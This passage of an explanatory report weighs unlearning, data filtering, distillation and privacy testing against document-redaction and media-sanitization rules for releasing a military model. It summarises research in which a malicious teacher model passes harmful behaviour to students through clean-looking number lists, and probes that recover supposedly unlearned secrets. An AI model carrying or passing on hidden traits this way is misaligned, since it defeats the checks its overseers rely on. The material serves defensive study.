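The study has limits as a guide to military secrets. Biology is a broad subject with its own vocabulary, so a list of terms catches much of the relevant text. Such a list could miss a sentence saying that fuel will reach Velm on May 9, because it contains no unusual word. Wrong labels, like those on the old nuclear documents, could also let secrets past a filter. The questions measured average knowledge of a field, so a model could score no better than chance and still contain one important fact.

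In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) followed up on document filtering by removing individual word fragments rather than whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and found that their method reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to related knowledge they wanted to keep. For their largest models, they estimate that the filtering made learning medicine take about 7,000 times as much computing power.

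They also report that filtering can tolerate some wrong labels if training is large enough. This is more reassuring for a whole field of knowledge than for a single secret. Removing most of the text about a field leaves the model ignorant of most of the subject, but one missed document may contain the entire secret. Filtering out fragments also amounts to redacting the training data, because the surrounding sentence stays and a model can learn from it.

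Filtering would probably cost the Pentagon much less than training a model from scratch, because contractors could start from the company's original model and repeat only the military training, without the forbidden reports. They would need a separate model for each level of access. A department with hundreds of compartments couldn't train one for every combination, but it might manage a few broad levels.

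### Training a new model on a cleaned model's answers

Filtering requires the developer to sort the training data, which may be hard if there is a lot of it or if nobody kept it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) instead used distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Their teacher had already gone through unlearning.

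The researchers first tested ordinary unlearning under unusually favorable conditions. They took a model that had the unwanted knowledge and trained it to imitate a model that had never had it. It imitated that model well, so judging by its answers, the unlearning had worked. But a little retraining quickly brought the unwanted ability back. When they gave the same training to a model that started from random weights, it also learned the behavior but was much slower to recover the unwanted ability.

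The toy model of the Tarnwick cat shows why this can happen. After unlearning, it gave "Biscuit" and "Tiger" equal scores but kept the secret in its hidden state. A new student is trained only to match those equal scores, so its training does not push it to develop a hidden state that tells the two names apart.

Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tested a compromise called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model with random noise and then repairs it by distillation. In simplified form, each weight becomes

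new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × noise

The student is an exact copy of the unlearned model if α is 0, and none of the old weights remain if α is 1. With α at 0.6, a weight of 0.50 contributes 0.20 to its replacement, and the rest is noise. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but makes the model take longer to repair.

Lee and colleagues tested UNDO by trying to remove Korean from a model that also knew English, and multiplication and division from one that also knew addition and subtraction. At the strongest setting, UNDO resisted retraining about as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much computing power as training from scratch, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the original training data.

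The models in these tests were small, and Korean is much easier to define than a set of military secrets. The researchers also tested the method with a 2-billion-weight model on WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge. It made unlearning more robust there too, but the model lost more of its general knowledge than in the other tests, which the researchers attributed partly to too little training during the repair.

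Distillation also passes on any secrets that remain in the teacher's outputs. A student that closely imitated one of the leaky models tested by Reisizadeh and colleagues would learn to leak too. Distillation is therefore a possible remedy for output suppression, but the developer has to fix the outputs first.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A teacher model can pass a trait to a student model even when the teacher's outputs look clean. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that wasn't just numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a student, another copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterward, although the word "owl" never appeared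 in the training data.

More worrying traits also passed on. One teacher had become generally malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues had it write number lists, then removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Students trained on these lists still gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, while students of an ordinary teacher almost never did. Traits also passed through code and written reasoning, and the researchers couldn't reliably detect them by having a model inspect the data.

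The effect depended on the student and teacher starting from the same or closely related weights. Suppose two scores share a weight s:

score of "Biscuit" = s + b

score of the number 7 = s + n

All three weights start at 0 in both models. The teacher learns the cat's name, which raises s and b to 1. Its score for "Biscuit" rises to 2, and its score for 7 rises to 1. The student then trains only on numbers until its score for 7 reaches 1, which raises s and n to 0.5 each. Its score for "Biscuit" also rises to 0.5, although its training data never mentioned the cat.

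Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this for small changes. If d is the change in the teacher's weights and the matrix J describes how much each weight affects the outputs on the chosen inputs, the teacher's outputs change by Jd. One small training step toward those outputs moves the student in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own change is

dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

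which can't be negative. So the student moves toward the teacher or, if the chosen outputs don't depend on d at all, gets no push in that direction. A student with different starting weights has no such guarantee, because the weights it uses for numbers may have nothing to do with the cat.

The theorem covers one small training step, and real training takes many. The language experiments transferred preferences and general behavior, so they don't show that a list of numbers could pass on the date of a fuel shipment. A test with a tiny image network is closer to a transfer of knowledge. The student trained on random noise to match teacher outputs that had no defined meaning, and it learned to recognize more than half of a set of handwritten digits, compared with about 10% for guessing.

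Later work gives mixed evidence on how hard the transfer is to prevent. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) traced much of it to the few points in the text where teachers with different preferences would choose different words. Leaving these points out of training mostly removed the effect, and even rephrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. But *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali et al., 2026) showed that examples selected from ordinary datasets could give models hidden preferences, and these selections worked across different kinds of model. Using a different starting model may therefore protect against accidental transfer but not against someone who deliberately chooses data to cause it.

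For distillation, the safest student starts from unrelated or fully random weights, as in the first experiment by Lee and colleagues. UNDO keeps part of the old weights to save computation, so the student and teacher still share some of the starting point that makes hidden transfer possible. Its good results against retraining suggest that little of the removed ability survived, but those tests measured only that ability, not other traits of the teacher.

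### Which of these is a tearline?

Distillation is the closest to a tearline, because the new model is trained on text or probabilities from a better-informed model, never on the secret originals. The main difference is that a tearline's author knows which fact is secret and writes a few sentences that avoid it, which another official can read in a minute. A teacher model may produce billions of probabilities, and the owl experiment shows that reading the data wouldn't necessarily reveal what it passes on to the new model.

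A filtered model is more like a report by somebody who never had access to the secret. This is safer in one respect, because an author can't reveal what they don't know. But the filtered model can still infer the secret from related facts, and it loses the substance that a tearline would have kept. If the intercept about Velm were filtered out, a contractor would have a model with no information about the call or the fuel.

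The contractor could put the substance back by training the model on the tearlines instead of the originals. Agencies already write tearlines for many threat reports, so some of this text exists and has been approved for a wider audience. No published study seems to have compared a model trained this way with one trained on redacted or filtered reports. Such a model would at least have no intercepts to unlearn. But reviewers approved the tearlines one at a time, and a model trained on thousands of them might combine their details to reveal something no reviewer approved for release.

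## Procedures for certifying that something is safe to release

No matter how someone prepares a release, someone else has to approve it, and approval can mean very different things. The NSA's redaction guide is meant to ensure that chosen words are no longer in a file. Rules for discarded hard drives are meant to ensure that nobody can recover any data from them. British research facilities that release trained models try to ensure that a model reveals little about any one person in its training data.

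### The NSA's redaction guide

NSA's *Redacting with Confidence* (2005) came out in December 2005, the same year as the Calipari report. It covers reports that start as Microsoft Word documents and go out as PDFs. Its main rule is to delete sensitive material, because people can almost always recover what a computer document only hides or covers. The analyst follows these steps:

1. Save a copy of the report under a new name that gives nothing away.
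2. Turn off Track Changes, the Word feature that records edits.
3. Delete every sensitive passage, chart and image, and all comments.
4. Read the copy again, including headers, footers, captions and footnotes.
5. Copy what remains into a new blank document, preferably one section at a time.
6. Convert the new document to PDF with three settings switched off, then review the result.

The fifth step leaves out information that Word stores about how the document was written, and it gives the analyst another chance to spot a missed secret. The three settings in the last step would carry metadata, comments, and a copy of the Word file into the PDF.

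If a deletion would disturb the layout, the guide suggests filling the space with a row of Xs or a gray rectangle the size of the missing image. This keeps the pages in order but also preserves much of the information in the gap's width, which Bland and colleagues later measured.

An analyst who follows the steps can be fairly sure that the deleted words aren't in the PDF. But the steps can't detect a secret that the analyst didn't recognize, and they don't test what readers could infer from what remains in the document.

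The NSA tried the procedure with Word 2000 and two versions of Adobe Acrobat, and expected other recent versions to work similarly. In *sanitizing word documents*, Bott (2006) expressed surprise at that statement. The criticism is fair, since the guide itself lists Word XP and Word 2003 as common at the time. The NSA's *Redacting with Confidence* (2008) gave new steps for Word 2007, which had a different interface and new features. Approval of a model would go out of date in the same way, because any further training produces an untested version.

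### What flattening removes and leaves

Flattening a document removes material that the analyst didn't delete. Software draws each page as it appears on screen and saves only the pixels. The new file leaves out hidden text, comments, layers and attachments, so the analyst doesn't have to find each one. On a smaller scale, Word's conversion to PDF reduces an embedded Excel spreadsheet to a picture of its visible part, according to the NSA.

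Anything visible survives flattening, including a name the editor missed and faint letters under a box that isn't completely black. The width of the gap left by a removed word also survives, which can help a reader work out what the word was. At 300 dots per inch, the gaps left by "Biscuit" and "Tiger" in 12-point type differ by about 33 dots. Readers also can't search a flattened page until someone runs OCR on it.

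Distillation, in which a new model learns only from the old one's outputs, is the nearest equivalent to flattening a document so that only its visible content remains. A reviewer can read a whole flattened page before it goes out, but nobody can read every answer a model could give.

### Clearing, purging and destroying storage media

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the general US guidelines for erasing storage media as Special Publication 800-88. The current edition, Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. For most techniques, the new edition refers readers to an engineering standard, to NSA specifications or to a standard that their own organization has approved (NIST, 2025).

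Chandramouli and Hibbard describe three levels of sanitization in their July 2025 draft. The last column of this table gives a rough equivalent for models and is not part of the draft.

| Level | Protects against | Device afterward | Rough equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Simple recovery through the normal interface | Usable | Output suppression |
| Purge | The most advanced laboratory methods | Possibly usable | Unlearning that withstands every probe and retraining attack |
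| Destroy | The most advanced laboratory methods | Unusable | Deleting every copy of the weights |

Overwriting a drive with new data is a common way to clear it. People used to do this as many as 39 times, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against repeated passes because they add very little protection. Overwriting also misses any storage that the user can't address. In one of their examples, the user can address only 900 of a drive's 1,024 gigabytes, so old data may survive in the other 124.

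A much faster method for drives that encrypt everything is to erase the encryption key. This usually takes a fraction of a second and leaves the data unreadable. The method works only if the drive encrypted the data from the start and no other copy of the key exists.

The rules for classified media are stricter. STIG Viewer's *Classified Material Destruction* (2025), a copy of a Defense Department checklist, states that overwriting cannot declassify a hard drive. After clearing, a drive may be reused only at its original classification level. Before it leaves that environment, the department must destroy it or sanitize it well enough to defeat known laboratory attacks, though sanitizing may make it unusable.

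The checklist is about devices and doesn't mention model weights. If the department applied the same logic to weights, a military model that had merely stopped answering questions about a secret could stay on its classified network but couldn't move to one with a lower classification. The probes that Reisizadeh and colleagues used on hidden states are equivalent to a laboratory attack, and the unlearned models tested didn't withstand them well.

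The NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) covers devices that held information classified up to top secret, and its procedures are supposed to leave them unusable. Staff can burn an ordinary hard drive at more than 670°C, break it up in an approved machine, or demagnetize it and then bend the disks inside. For a newer kind of drive that uses heat to record data, burning is the only approved method. Staff also mix debris from different devices where they can.

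A few exceptions allow gentler methods. Some computer memory loses its contents within an hour once the power is off, and staff can wipe a printer's drum with a cloth.

After sanitization, an official decides that what remains is unclassified. The NSA calls this decision "administrative declassification" and notes that it is unrelated to declassifying information. The Energy Department's regulation makes the same distinction between information and matter.

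### Why a useful model can't meet the same standard

Rules for sanitizing storage media can provide strong guarantees because none of the data has to be kept. If a program actually sets every bit on a drive to zero, the result is the same whatever the drive held before, so nobody can work out the original contents from it.

A model that ends up with the same weights whatever its training data has learned nothing from that data. To stay useful, it has to keep some of what it learned. Let S be the secret, U the useful knowledge that the model must keep and W its cleaned weights. If somebody with the weights can recover all of U from them, then

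I(S; W) ≥ I(S; U)

where I is mutual information, as in the theorem about hidden states. The weights must reveal at least as much about the secret as the useful knowledge does.

In the Tarnwick example with eight possible names, a reader starts with three bits of uncertainty about the cat's name. The receipt shows that the name has seven letters, which leaves four names and removes one bit. A model that must retain the receipt therefore keeps at least one bit of information about the name, however good the unlearning is.

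If the useful knowledge is unrelated to the secret, complete removal is possible in principle, though the engineer still has to achieve it. Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organization knows where its information is stored, which is usually true of a drive but not of a model.

They also discuss erasing only part of a device, which is closer to unlearning. They prefer to erase the whole device whenever possible because it's hard to verify that sensitive data didn't spill into other areas. Partial erasure is more reliable on a drive that encrypts each customer's data with a different key. When one customer leaves, the owner can erase that customer's key and keep everyone else's data.

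A contractor could try something similar with a model by leaving the company's original weights unchanged and training a separate set of added weights, called an adapter, on each group of reports. Deleting an adapter would remove what the model had learned from that group. But the contractor would have to sort the reports before training, and a secret that also appeared in another group would remain in that group's adapter.

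### Releasing models from British research facilities

Trusted research environments are secure computer systems where approved researchers can analyze health, tax, education or police records. Researchers normally take out only summaries, such as averages and graphs, after staff have checked them. A common rule is to withhold any figure based on fewer than three people.

These checks don't work for trained models, because even a simple model is usually too big to read, and people can't tell by looking at it whether it reveals personal data. GRAIMatter, a project led by the University of Dundee, proposed a procedure in DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models*.

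Researchers who want to take a model out of the facility have to discuss the risks with its staff before any training, while they are applying for the data. Their application describes the risks, planned controls and expected benefits so that whoever is responsible for the data can weigh them.

Starting early matters because some kinds of model are riskier than others. An instance-based model stores exact copies of some training records to compare with new cases, so anyone who opens the file may find real patients' records. The recommendations include extra controls for such models, such as training them on grouped data.

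Facility staff also set aside some of the records and never show them to the researchers. In the next step, the staff use these records to attack the finished model themselves.

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if everyone in the data took part in a cancer drug trial. In an attribute inference attack, an attacker already knows a few things about a person and uses the model to work out something else about them.

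Suppose staff try a membership attack on 1,000 training records and 1,000 records they held out of training. If the attack identifies ten training records with certainty and guesses at random on the rest, it will be right about 50.25% of the time, which is close to chance even though ten patients have been exposed.

The two main kinds of control in the recommendations are reducing how much personal data the model holds and limiting how people can query it after release. A contract with whoever receives the model backs the query limits, and an outside party should test whether they work. A facility that relies on query limits has to keep control of the model file.

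A facility doesn't have to adopt every recommended measure, and might find two light controls sufficient or rely on a single strong one. Facilities already have a general rule that staff approve an output only after confirming that it doesn't disclose personal data, so a model that fails this check should not leave the facility. If a model is released, the facility should save a copy of the software that produced it so that an auditor can reproduce the result. The model may also legally count as personal data, in which case the recipient may need a data sharing agreement.

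GRAIMatter considers careless researchers, outside attackers and researchers who deliberately hide data in a model file. The redaction guides don't cover deliberate hiding. *Redaction of PDF Files Using Adobe Acrobat Professional X*, for instance, explicitly excludes the covert release of classified information. A dishonest insider who used just one bit of each weight in a model with a billion weights could hide 125 megabytes of stolen data in the file.

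The main limitation for the Pentagon's plan is that the recommendations cover only models trained entirely on data inside the facility. The Pentagon intends to adapt models that were first trained elsewhere.

### SACRO-ML

The free software package SACRO-ML, which grew partly out of GRAIMatter, carries out many of these tests. According to Ecosyste.ms' *sacro-ml*, a copy of the project's public page, one part of the package estimates the risk before training from the type of model, its settings and the data, so a facility can avoid training a model that it would later have to refuse. The other part attacks the finished model and writes a short, readable report. It starts with measurements of the model's structure that need little computation and can show whether the slower attacks are worth running.

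One of the slower attacks is the likelihood ratio attack. The tester trains many "shadow models" on similar data, some with a certain person's record and some without it, and looks at how confident each is about that record. The score is

ratio = chance of this confidence with the record / chance of this confidence without it

Suppose the model under test is 96% confident about a patient. If 40% of the shadow models trained with her record are about that confident, but only 5% of those trained without it are, the ratio is 8. If she was equally likely beforehand to be in or out of the training data, the chance that she was in it is now 8/9, or about 89%.

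The example on SACRO-ML's project page uses a public breast cancer dataset and 100 shadow models. Training that many small tumor classifiers takes little compute, but training 100 large language models for one test would be far too expensive. SACRO-ML's attacks also target models that sort cases into classes, so they don't test whether a chatbot would repeat part of a report.

The page doesn't list any model that a facility has released or refused to release because of these tests. It shows 37 downloads in one month from the main site for Python software, but this is a poor measure of use because one download could serve a whole facility and some may come from automated systems. The developers released version 1.4.0 in July 2025, so they were still working on the package three years after the first recommendations.

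GRAIMatter recommended that facilities list released models in public registers, along with the controls on each model. A register would also need to include models that were refused release, because a list of releases alone wouldn't show whether the tests had ever prevented one.

### The SAILS program

US intelligence agencies have also looked for ways to stop models from revealing their training data. In January 2019, their research arm, IARPA, published a draft announcement for a program called Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems (SAILS). According to Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI*, teams would compete in four rounds over 24 months to build models for text, faces and voices that could withstand attacks.

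The IARPA program covered membership inference and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's predictions. The teams had to defend against attackers who knew everything about the model and attackers who knew very little. IARPA was open to changes to the model's training, its design, or the processing before and after it.

Route Fifty's article came out months before the program was due to start in November 2019, so it is evidence of the agencies' goals but not of the teams' results. More than seven years before the Pentagon's plan became public, IARPA saw the danger of models revealing their training data.

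### Is a model safer to release than its data?

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that a released model may pose less risk than released data. This is plausible for the kinds of model that British facilities handle. Anyone who gets a table of patient records can read every row, while someone with a model has to attack it and may get only probabilities.

Tests can also make an attack look more useful than it would be in practice. The 89% for the patient in the example depends on even odds at the start. Suppose instead that only one in 1,000 people the attacker might ask about was in the data. The same ratio of 8 then gives

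8 × 1/999 ≈ 0.008

so the chance that she was in the data is still below 1%. An attacker who already suspects that she took part would learn more.

The argument is weaker for language models, because an attacker may be able to recover whole passages of text, as in the *TRACE* experiments.

Comparing the risk of sharing a model with the risk of sharing its training data also sets a low standard for secrets. A hospital may reasonably ask whether sharing a model is safer than sharing records, since researchers need one or the other. The Pentagon would never publish its intelligence reports, so a model that revealed a tenth of their contents could still be far too dangerous to release.

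### Protecting a person and protecting a fact

Health researchers want a model to learn general facts about disease but nothing specific to any one patient, whereas a military secret may itself be a general fact.

Suppose 500 repair reports, each about a different truck, show that the Northern Brigade's trucks won't start below −10°C. A model trained on them could learn this weakness without memorizing any report. Staff who ran a membership attack would see little difference between the model's responses to the training reports and to reports they had set aside, because both contain the same pattern. The model would therefore pass the test, even though it would reveal the weakness to anyone who asked.

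The usual defenses against membership attacks could even make this worse. These attacks work best on models that have memorized their training examples and perform poorly on new ones, so engineers often add training data. With more repair reports, the model would depend less on each one but learn more reliably that the trucks fail in the cold.

SAILS at least included this problem in its aims. Besides individual examples, IARPA wanted to protect statistical information about the training data, which would cover a pattern like the one in the repair reports. Such a defense would have to hide some patterns and keep the rest, because the patterns make the model useful.

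Differential privacy has the same limit. It guarantees that adding or removing one record can't change the chance of any result by more than a certain factor:

chance with the record ≤ e^ε × chance without it

A smaller ε means stronger protection but usually a less useful model. Under the standard definition, one record can raise the chance of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is an increase of about 11% when ε is 0.1. (DARE UK's glossary gives the factor as ε instead of e^ε.)

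This could help with a secret that appears in only one document, such as a single report of Colonel Varga's phone call. But if 100 reports mention the call, their combined limit is e^(100 × 0.1), a factor of about 22,000, which is too loose to be useful. To restore the 11% limit for the whole group, the contractor would have to reduce ε to 0.001 for each report, and the extra noise could ruin the rest of the model. The contractor would also need to know how many reports mention the call, including those that don't name Varga.
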